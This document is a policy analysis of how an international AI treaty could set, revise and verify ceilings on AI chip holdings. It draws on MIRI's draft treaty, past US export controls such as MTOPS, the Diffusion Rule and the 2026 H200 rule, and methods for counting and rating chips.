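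The choice of model greatly affects how much work a fixed stock of chips can do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, worked out how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build with it, and multiplied by the number of agents each could run. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less computation, the figure was 8 billion, or 11 to 57 times as many. The more efficient model is less capable, so for now an owner gives up some quality for the extra hours. If efficient models catch up with today's best, a party will get those hours without losing quality or adding chips.

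MIRI's draft treaty responds to this by restricting research as well as chips. Its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP relies on what MIRI calls a gamble that this much computation is not enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins. MIRI puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run at the legal limit could match R1 after about 15 months. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after it is proposed. At that rate of improvement, the computation needed for a given capability would by then have fallen three- to ninefold.

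Research limits are meant to stop that slide. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which need approval, monitors would probably work from a list of algorithms that existed before the treaty. A developer who used a newer one would break the research rules. MIRI adds that forecasters can predict a model's performance from its training computation only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, so freezing algorithms would also make it easier to judge whether the limit was set at the right level.

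The alternative is to keep lowering the limits, which soon becomes impractical for small groups of chips. To offset three years of progress at threefold a year, MIRI's allowance of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would have to fall to 0.6. A single H100 would then exceed the limit, and clusters of 16 are already hard to find.

However, research is harder to police than hardware because it needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run and its results can spread as text. MIRI expects enforcement to become even harder if AI systems that can do AI research become widely available. Such systems could also speed up progress beyond threefold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

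## Choosing how the ceiling changes over time

Treaty parties can raise a ceiling whenever it looks out of date, write a schedule of future ceilings at the start, tie one party's ceiling to another's total, or let an expert body decide. US export rules include examples of the first three methods, but the fourth exists only in draft treaties. Most of these export rules governed sales or single machines, not holdings, but they show who presses for changes and what can go wrong.

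### Raising the number when it looks out of date

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers because buyers could use them for military purposes. Officials rated each machine by its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for any machine above a threshold. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the system several times. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a higher MTOPS figure meant greater raw speed but did not show how well a machine would perform a given task.

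In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 members, including China, India, Israel and Russia, and its threshold rose quickly:

| Date | Threshold for tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| By January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures for 1996 and 2000 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), and the last figure comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The Register (2001) reports that the Clinton administration raised the threshold to 85,000 in its final year. By GAO's count, presidents revised the controls seven times from 1993 to January 2002 and raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, or about 2.4-fold a year.

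The evidence behind these decisions was often thin. GAO found that the 1996 change relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that nobody could control such computers any longer. The 2002 threshold was based on hardware that was not yet widely available. The White House had told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which come close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and it listed ten companies. When GAO asked those companies in May, only Unisys was making such a server.

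That forecast came from the industry. An exporters' group had asked the government in August 2001 for a higher threshold, and Defense Department officials told GAO that industry representatives had called China the long-term market that mattered. Commerce Department officials said they had done no formal study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. Commerce rejected GAO's criticism and said it had reviewed the matter thoroughly. But the law also required an analysis of military uses and of the effect on national security, and GAO found both inadequate. If officials revise a ceiling on request, it is likely to suit sellers, because they have the most reason to ask.

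In December 2000 GAO also reported that government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS, the unit used for the threshold, was "outdated and invalid". It did not account for new processor designs or for clusters. People had already linked ordinary computers, none of which needed a licence, into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold for a single machine. A ceiling on total holdings would avoid the clustering problem, but its unit could still become outdated as hardware changes.

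The government raised the threshold twice more in MTOPS before replacing the unit. On 24 April 2006, more than five years after GAO's finding, it adopted adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraFLOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The formula counts operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. This formula would be of little use for AI chips, which mostly calculate with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

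The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) adopted the new formula to carry out a December 2005 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries (33 in 2002) that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States had earlier raised its ceiling to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the group's consensus, and State Department officials told GAO that this might make later agreements harder to reach. Under a treaty, no party could raise its own ceiling that way. Each revision would need a negotiation, so the number would probably stay out of date for longer.

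### A schedule written in advance

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is best known for its fixed country quota, but it also contained an allowance that rose every few months. A company could apply to become a National Validated End User, which meant accepting strict security conditions for its data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then let it hold up to these totals in each country where it had approval:

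| Period | Allowance (million TPP) | H100s, to the nearest thousand | GB300s, with 4-bit speed counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 | 10,550 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 | 15,825 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 | 21,100 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 26,375 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 | 31,650 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 44,837 |
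| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 58,025 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 71,212 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 | 84,400 |

BIS seems to have set the schedule in H100s and then converted it to TPP. If an H100 has a TPP of 15,825, every figure in the schedule is an exact multiple of 10,000 chips, with steps of 20,000 chips a quarter at first and 50,000 later. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the final allowance as 320,000 H100s.

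BIS based the schedule on the cluster size it expected the largest training runs to need, and aimed to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind. The forecast was somewhat low. In the last quarter of 2026 the allowance would have been 270,000 H100s, slightly less than xAI's Colossus had in June 2025, so the gap would have been about a year and a half. Colossus 2 had more than five times the allowance by November 2026.

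Companies would have gained the most from this design because they could have planned data centres two or three years ahead. BIS gave predictability for industry as a reason for publishing the figures. However, the company allowances didn't limit the total number of chips in a country. Several companies could each have held their full allowance in one country, on top of that country's own quota. One company with approval in three countries could have held 960,000 H100s by 2027.

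The allowance applied to installed chips, so it was closer to a ceiling on holdings than most export limits are. Chips that broke down, or the owner resold or moved elsewhere, no longer counted. The rule's text treats the fixed country quota the same way, although BIS planned to track that quota by adding up licences.

BIS set no figures beyond 2027 because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing, and promised a yearly review with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The government rescinded most of the rule before the first review could happen. Treaty drafters would face the same uncertainty, so a treaty schedule needs a clause for what happens after its last date. If the final figure stays in force, the ceiling becomes fixed, and if it lapses, there is no ceiling.

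A schedule can also tighten the limit over time. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It suggest a staged start. Owners would have 10 days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and bring them under monitoring, then 30 days to do the same for those above 10,000, and so on. This would give inspectors time to build the capacity to find smaller sites, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips, which is why MIRI's main text starts with a low limit.

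### A share of another party's total

A ceiling can keep pace with changes in hardware without a forecast if it is set as a percentage of what someone else has. The US rule of January 2026 on exports to China uses a percentage, but in a form that means the ceiling hardly changes.

To qualify for review, a chip must first have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM and in graphics cards. McGuire joins the two limits with "or" in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, but the Bureau of Industry and Security uses "and" throughout the regulation, and IAPS interprets it the same way in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. The difference matters for unusual designs such as Cerebras's WSE-3, which keeps its data in SRAM. It might easily pass a test of DRAM bandwidth, but its advertised speed works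 out to a TPP of two million, so it could qualify for review only if the rule used "or".

The binding paragraph of the rule sets the volume limit in aggregate TPP. The TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States, for the same chips, counting from their first US shipment to the date of the application. BIS's introduction to the rule refers only to "shipments of the product", and McGuire describes the limit as a number of chips. Counting chips gives the same answer as long as both sides of the comparison consist of identical chips.

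The words "the same chips" usefully prevent NVIDIA from using this route for another chip designed around the rules, as the H20 was. The rule identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and power use, so a version with different figures would probably count as a separate product with its own US sales. A chip that NVIDIA made only for China would have no US sales, so its ceiling, set at half of US sales, would be zero.

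*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates how many chips the 50 per cent limit allows. It starts from sales of two million H200s, assumes that 85 per cent went to US customers, and halves that number to get 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds about 40,000 H200-equivalents, for a total of almost 900,000. If the government also approved the H100 and every other chip that qualifies, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS puts China's own production in 2026 at about 390,000 H200-equivalents. About 879,000 chips had been licensed by May 2026, close to CNAS's lower total of almost 900,000.

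This ceiling, set at half of total US purchases of the H200, will barely grow because those purchases levelled off after American buyers moved on to Blackwell chips in early 2025. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said on the rule's release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), but this rule has no mechanism for adapting to them. CNAS expects the American lead to widen if US computing power keeps growing at its past rate.

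The ceiling would change in jumps, each time officials made a new product eligible. McGuire calls the formula a dangerous precedent for this reason. If officials applied it to the GB300, it could allow sales of 2.5 million of those chips to China. Measured by 8-bit speed, they equal 6.3 million H100s, about seven times CNAS's estimate for the chips now covered. McGuire calculates that these sales would add more than ten times the computing power China would install in 2027 from its own chips.

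Both critics also doubt the conditions attached to the rule. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US customers. CNAS thinks exporters cannot credibly certify this, because the H200 uses the same manufacturing process and packaging lines as the better Blackwell chips, and the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold their output for the year. NVIDIA's change of production in early 2026 supports this view. According to the Institute for Progress, the company made about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese orders, then paused while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to Rubin chips for US demand. McGuire adds that the Commerce Department could hardly ever prove that an exporter knew its certificate was false. Because the administration can rewrite the rule or approve sales above the limit,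 CNAS describes it as a statement of current policy more than a hard constraint.

A ceiling set as a share of the whole US stock would instead rise and fall with that stock. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed such a ceiling in a letter to the commerce secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). China's total computing power, including both the chips it makes and those it buys, would stay at or below 10 per cent of America's. Each chip sold to China could also be at most marginally better than the best one China could make in commercial quantities. BIS would update that second limit from a yearly intelligence assessment. Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" and argued that earlier controls had focused too much on particular chips and too little on the total.

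Moolenaar names four measures for individual chips, including TPP and memory bandwidth, but no unit for the 10 per cent limit. The letter compares numbers of chips, with up to 200,000 from Huawei in 2025 against about 14 million deployed by US companies, or 1.4 per cent. The US is estimated to have 7 to 9 times as much computing power as China, which puts China at 11 to 14 per cent. By that measure, China is already over the limit and could buy nothing. If the US stock grew 2.6-fold a year and China added no chips, China would fall below the limit within five months.

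The estimate of China's total matters as much as the percentage. McGuire's figure for Huawei's output in 2025 is four times the one in the letter. Under a share ceiling, a party's allowance depends on the other side's total, so it has to trust that total. A US official who wanted to block a sale could use a high estimate of Chinese production or a low estimate of American holdings.

The Diffusion Rule's percentage caps were easier to apply because they were based on a company's own stock, which it knew, so nobody had to estimate a rival's. The Bureau of Industry and Security let validated companies from partner countries place at most 25 per cent of their total AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, outside those countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with two million H100-equivalents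 could have put 140,000 in one non-partner country, and that limit would have risen as its total grew.

A ceiling set as a share of a rival's total protects the leader's position, so it suits the United States if the aim is to stay ahead of China. It also gives China an allowance that grows with the US total, without further negotiation. But it puts no limit on the leader, so both sides' holdings can keep growing, which makes it a poor choice for a treaty meant to limit how powerful anyone's AI can become.

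### Revision by an expert body

Such a treaty may need a ceiling that falls as algorithms improve. None of the US rules was designed for that. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, an international agency called the ISIA would assess MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and change it as needed.

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap describes the procedure for changing its limits in more detail. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulates training above 10²¹, and describes both thresholds as imperfect proxies. The drafters expected dangerous systems to need less computation over time. Governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold for the ban, while an international agency would adjust both thresholds. A treaty based on this draft would have to settle which of them prevails when they disagree. The agency could also lift the ban if it found compelling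 evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

The same draft shows why the revisers need the power to change the unit as well as the number. It defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train largely in 16 or 8 bits, so a lawyer could argue that an 8-bit run contains no FLOPs. Changing the threshold would not fix this. The same thing happened with MTOPS, when the government kept raising the threshold even though its own experts considered the unit invalid.

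Governments may not want to hand over these decisions. In 2000 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to look for something better than the existing computer controls. The Departments of Commerce and Defense replied that they were already reviewing similar issues, but provided no documents when GAO asked for them. An international body would require more trust than such a panel, since its members would set limits on their rivals and on their own countries.

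Cuts are also harder to carry out than increases. If a country holds a million H100s and the ceiling falls by two-thirds, the chips' owners have to give up about 667,000 of them, which cost roughly $21 billion at mid-2025 prices. The owners would press the experts to find that algorithms had improved less than feared, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely enough to allow that finding. Under the earlier draft, a government that objected to a decision could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were at stake.

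If the old number stays in force whenever the experts deadlock, any party that wants a looser limit benefits from delay. Drafters could reverse this by having the ceiling fall by a set fraction each year unless the body votes for a different figure. Delay would then tighten the limit, and a party that wanted more chips would have to produce evidence for a higher ceiling.

### One ceiling over five years

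Suppose party B starts with a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed, and party A holds ten million. A has no ceiling, and its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock in Epoch AI's recent estimate. The computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The four designs work as follows:

- **Occasional revision:** every two years, the parties raise B's ceiling to 10 per cent of A's stock.
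- **Schedule:** the drafters expected A's stock to double each year, so B's ceiling doubles each year.
- **Share:** B's ceiling is always 10 per cent of A's stock.
- **Expert body:** the experts cut B's ceiling by two-thirds each year, so that the best model B can train never improves.

| B's ceiling (million H100-equivalents) | Occasional revision | Schedule | Share | Expert body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
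| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After 1 year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.33 |
| After 2 years | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 0.11 |
| After 3 years | 6.8 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 0.037 |
| After 4 years | 45.7 | 16.0 | 45.7 | 0.012 |
| After 5 years | 45.7 | 32.0 | 118.8 | 0.004 |
| Training capacity after 5 years, including better algorithms (start = 1) | 11,100 | 7,800 | 28,900 | 1 |

With occasional revision, B's ceiling falls from 10 per cent of A's stock to about 1.5 per cent just before each increase. B would spend much of every cycle pressing for an early revision, and A would have reason to stall. The schedule avoids that argument, but its forecast was too low, so after five years B's ceiling is only 2.7 per cent of A's stock. If A's stock had doubled each year, as forecast, the schedule and the share would have given the same figures.

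The share keeps B at exactly 10 per cent, but it lets B's training capacity grow more than any other design does. It also depends on A's growth, which may not last. If A kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have 1.2 billion H100-equivalents after five years, about 60 times as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Only the expert body holds training capacity constant, and it would achieve little by restricting B alone. To apply the same cuts to A, the treaty would have to reduce A from ten million H100-equivalents to about 41,000. B's final ceiling also depends heavily on the experts' estimate of progress. It would be about 31,000 H100-equivalents instead of 4,100 if the computation needed fell by only half each year. This sensitivity is a good reason to decide each cut on new evidence rather than fix the rate when the treaty is signed.

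A ceiling of 4,100 H100-equivalents is about 465 Rubin GPUs, which fit in fewer than seven racks. A country that hid seven such racks from inspectors could hold twice what the ceiling allows.

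## Checking the ratings and the declared total

To check a party's declared total, the other parties have to confirm how many chips of each model it holds and how each model should be rated. Inspectors can count chips on site, but a rating has to come from a data sheet, a calculation or a laboratory test.

| Unit | What inspectors check on site | What a test of the chip can establish |
|---|---|---|
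| Chip count | Number of packages; serial numbers | Only that the chip works |
| TPP or H100-equivalents | The count, plus model and version | A minimum speed |
| Memory capacity | The count, plus model and version | Usable capacity, by filling the memory and reading it back |
| Memory bandwidth | The count, plus model and version | A minimum bandwidth |

### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method governments could use immediately. Inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Without the cameras, an owner could move chips to a site inspectors had already visited. Inspectors can also compare the chips' serial numbers with the makers' sales records. If the records show that a party bought a chip and inspectors don't find it at any site, the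 party has to account for it.

A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it a signal, and it would sign its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Foreign inspectors would not have to enter the building and would learn only roughly where the chip is. But anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart expect chips would need better security first.

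Neither method finds chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It had located the buildings housing 15 per cent, though it searched only for large sites. Governments could probably do better, but in a treaty's first years missing chips may well cause larger errors than wrong ratings.

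Production records can help check the declared total because few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An H100 needs five stacks of it, so if these companies delivered five million stacks for H100s, there can be at most one million H100s. This check doesn't work for chips without HBM, such as gaming cards.

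### How errors in the count and the ratings combine

Every unit based on performance or memory also depends on the count, because officials multiply each model's rating by the number of chips. Suppose a treaty caps holdings at one million H100-equivalents, and a country holds 350,000 GB300s and 220,000 H100s. Inspectors miss 3 per cent of the chips of each model. They also rate the GB300 at 36,000 instead of 40,000, which is 10 per cent too low. They could easily make that mistake, since 36,000 is the correct rating for the B300, the standalone version of the same GPU.

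| | GB300s counted | H100s counted | GB300 rating | Total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 350,000 | 220,000 | 40,000 | 1,104,000 |
| 3% of chips missed | 339,500 | 213,400 | 40,000 | 1,071,000 |
| GB300 rated 10% too low | 350,000 | 220,000 | 36,000 | 1,016,000 |
| Both errors | 339,500 | 213,400 | 36,000 | 985,000 |

The country is 10 per cent over the ceiling. With either error alone, its measured total would still be over, but both errors together make the total almost 11 per cent too low, so the country seems to comply. A plain chip count would be only 3 per cent too low.

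How much a missed chip lowers the total depends on its model. The inspectors missed 17,100 chips, which would have lowered the total by 1.5 per cent if all were H100s and by 3.9 per cent if all were GB300s. A country that hides chips will hide its fastest ones.

Rating errors are easier to fix than errors in the declared total, because one change to the conversion table corrects the figure for every chip of that model. Inspectors can also catch mislabelled chips by sampling. If 3 per cent of the chips at a site are not the version the owner declared, a random check of 100 chips has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the share is 1 per cent, inspectors need to check about 300 chips for the same chance. Sampling at a site can't detect undeclared chips kept elsewhere.

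### What a laboratory can prove

Inspectors can check the speed on a chip's data sheet without running the chip if they know its design. Lockwood does this for the H100 in *peak FLOPS*. Each tensor core performs 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, which count as 1,024 operations. The chip has 528 such cores, so it does 540,672 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that comes to 989 trillion operations a second, the published 16-bit speed. Lockwood calls such calculations "a bit contrived" because a processor's real clock speed depends on heat.

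The alternative is to time the chip on a large matrix multiplication. Chips rarely reach their theoretical peak, so the measured speed is only a lower bound on that peak.

The United States made laboratory tests a condition of its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, an independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It may charge for its work, but it can't have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and checks four figures from the licence application:

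- TPP
- memory bandwidth, including memory outside the package
- link bandwidth, which is the combined rate in both directions over all the chip's connections, except those to other chips in the same package
- the capacity of the memory inside the package.

Under the definitions of bandwidth, any connection to memory that doesn't count as link bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so a maker can't escape both limits by moving memory to another board.

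However, the laboratory has to confirm only that the chip performs at or below the declared figures. If an exporter declares a 16-bit speed of 800 TFLOP/s for an H100 and the laboratory's test program reaches 700, the result is consistent with the declaration, even though the chip's peak is 989. The BIS rule doesn't specify a test method or sample size, so whether the test catches an understated figure depends largely on how hard the laboratory tries to reach the chip's full speed.

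Exporters already have to state the chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP, but the laboratory doesn't have to check it. A treaty could require the laboratory to measure it, which would be useful because a chip that draws far less power than expected during a test is probably not running at full speed.

China would be unlikely to accept results from American laboratories alone, and BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Under a treaty, each side could test the same chips in its own laboratory. If the results differed, the parties should use the higher one, because a properly measured speed can fall short of the chip's peak but can't exceed it.

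### How chipmakers respond to a metric

Makers can also change the chip to suit the rule. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* describes the first US controls on AI chips, which took effect in October 2022. BIS controlled a chip only if it had both a speed rating of at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and links to other chips with a combined bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

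NVIDIA's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, met both conditions. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links make it less efficient to train one model on many chips, but the chips' speed at AI arithmetic was unchanged, so the H800 was legal to export with a TPP more than three times the threshold.

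The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips outside its controls were nearly as useful for training as the ones it had restricted. In October 2023 it dropped the link test and restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever their link speed. BIS wrote in its replies to public comments that it was keeping the link test, but the revised legal text for these chips does not include it. A separate entry for less powerful chips still has a lower link threshold of 150 gigabytes a second.

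The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, a chip's TPP per square millimetre of logic-die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained in guidance for exporters that this area includes only dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. A maker therefore can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 mm², so its performance density is 19.4.

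The density test closes a gap in a threshold based on speed alone. A maker could divide the H100's design into four small chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, which is below the 4,800 threshold. A buyer could then use the four together to get the original speed. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. BIS restricts data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more, which covers the quarter-sized chips. To get below 1,600, the maker would have to divide the design into ten chips.

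BIS set further density limits for slower chips. Under the combined limits, a data-centre chip with one die avoids every test only if its TPP is below 2,400, even at the maximum die size of 858 square millimetres. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and, if its die is as large as the H100's, a density of 2.9. NVIDIA could stay within the rules only by making a large chip with very low performance for its size.

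Under a ceiling, the density test matters only if the treaty exempts chips below a floor. With a TPP floor of 4,800, a country could hold 400,000 of the quarter-sized chips, equal to 100,000 H100s, and declare none of them. Drafters could close this gap by also counting data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. They would still need a memory test to include the H20.

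### Cases the conversion table has to settle

The treaty should rate chips by dense speed, but makers don't always publish it. According to Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), some companies give speeds with sparsity, although using it tends to make models less accurate. Halving those figures doesn't always give the dense speed, so officials should ask the maker for it. A laboratory can check the maker's answer by filling the matrices with random nonzero numbers, so the chip has no zeros to skip.

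Chips with disabled features are harder to rate. CSET reports that Intel disabled a set of fast instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first with microcode (low-level software inside the processor) and later by physically fusing off the circuits. NVIDIA made the H20 and several other products for China by disabling processing cores or links. If an owner could restore the H20's missing speed, the chip's rating might rise more than sixfold.

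US law doesn't clearly settle how to rate a chip if its maker has disabled part of it in software. The theoretical peak could include the disabled part, while the highest advertised speed, which BIS treats as the same figure, leaves it out. A treaty should accept the lower rating only if the change is permanent and a laboratory has tried and failed to reverse it. Otherwise, the chip should be rated as the full design. The January 2026 rule is a useful precedent because it requires exporters to explain any change to a model's specifications since launch.

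Gaming cards raise the question of whether a chip's intended use should matter. BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers do not design or market them for data centres. For faster gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, the 2023 rule let exporters notify BIS before shipping to China instead of applying for a full licence. But data-centre operators can buy gaming cards too. Three RTX 4090s have about the same TPP as one H100, so 300,000 of them would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents to a country's real total.

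Inspectors can't search every private home, so a treaty could leave out cards kept in homes but count any card above the floor that is in a data centre or belongs to an organisation with more than, say, 100 such cards. MIRI's drafters expect the most powerful desktop cards sold for AI work to count as AI chips, and leave the exact boundary to a technical body.

Some ordinary processors (CPUs) now cross the US thresholds too, because designers have added units for matrix arithmetic. CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need at least an expedited licence for China. Tesla's D1 chip and three processors from the American company Tachyum might need a full licence. CSET thinks BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs, since BIS's list of covered chip types leaves them out.

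CPUs are slow compared with AI chips, but data centres contain many of them. A million processors with a TPP of 1,600, the lowest that any of these controls covers, would add up to about 101,000 H100-equivalents. As far as CSET knew, companies were using CPUs mainly to run AI models rather than train them, so a ceiling aimed at training could reasonably leave out the slower ones. The same floor should apply to every processor, because if all CPUs were exempt, makers could put more and more AI hardware into products they called CPUs.

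The treaty should also count chips inside larger products. One company asked BIS to exempt computers with only one controlled chip. BIS refused because sellers could then have avoided the controls by building chips into other equipment.

Finally, some makers publish no specifications. US officials can restrict such chips by name, and Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* describes guidance that lists Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. But a conversion table needs a number for each chip. A laboratory test would give a minimum. For a rough maximum, inspectors could measure the area of the chip's logic dies and multiply it by the highest performance density they know of for a similar manufacturing process. If that density were the H100's 19.4, a chip with 600 square millimetres of logic could have a TPP of up to about 11,700. The table should use the maximum until the maker provides better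 evidence, so that makers can't get a lower rating by withholding specifications.

Small differences in ratings remain even when specifications are public. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* calculates a TPP of 20,800 for AMD's MI325X from a rounded speed, while AMD's more precise 8-bit speed gives 20,920. An owner whose cap allows 100,000 MI325Xs at the higher rating could hold about 580 more at the lower one.

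### A checklist for a draft ceiling

A draft is complete if two officials who have never met could use it to add up the same stock and get the same answer. They need an answer to each of these questions:

1. Unit: what does the ceiling add up? If it is chips, does a chip mean a die or a package?
2. Basis: which bit lengths count, and is the rating a dense, theoretical peak? The US approvals for 35,000 GB300s or their "equivalent" leave the basis open.
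3. Floor: which chips are too weak to count? Could a maker get below the floor by dividing a chip into smaller ones, or by cutting its speed and keeping its memory?
4. Table: does every version have its own rating, including versions with disabled features? Does the table take precedence over data sheets?
5. New models: what rating applies between a chip's first delivery and the parties' agreement on its entry in the table?
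6. Tolerance: how close to the ceiling can a measured total come before inspectors recount? If their totals may be 11 per cent too low, a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents calls for a recount at about 890,000.
7. Disputes: who decides a contested rating or count, and by what deadline? Which figure applies until then? If it is the lower one, the holder gains by dragging out the dispute.
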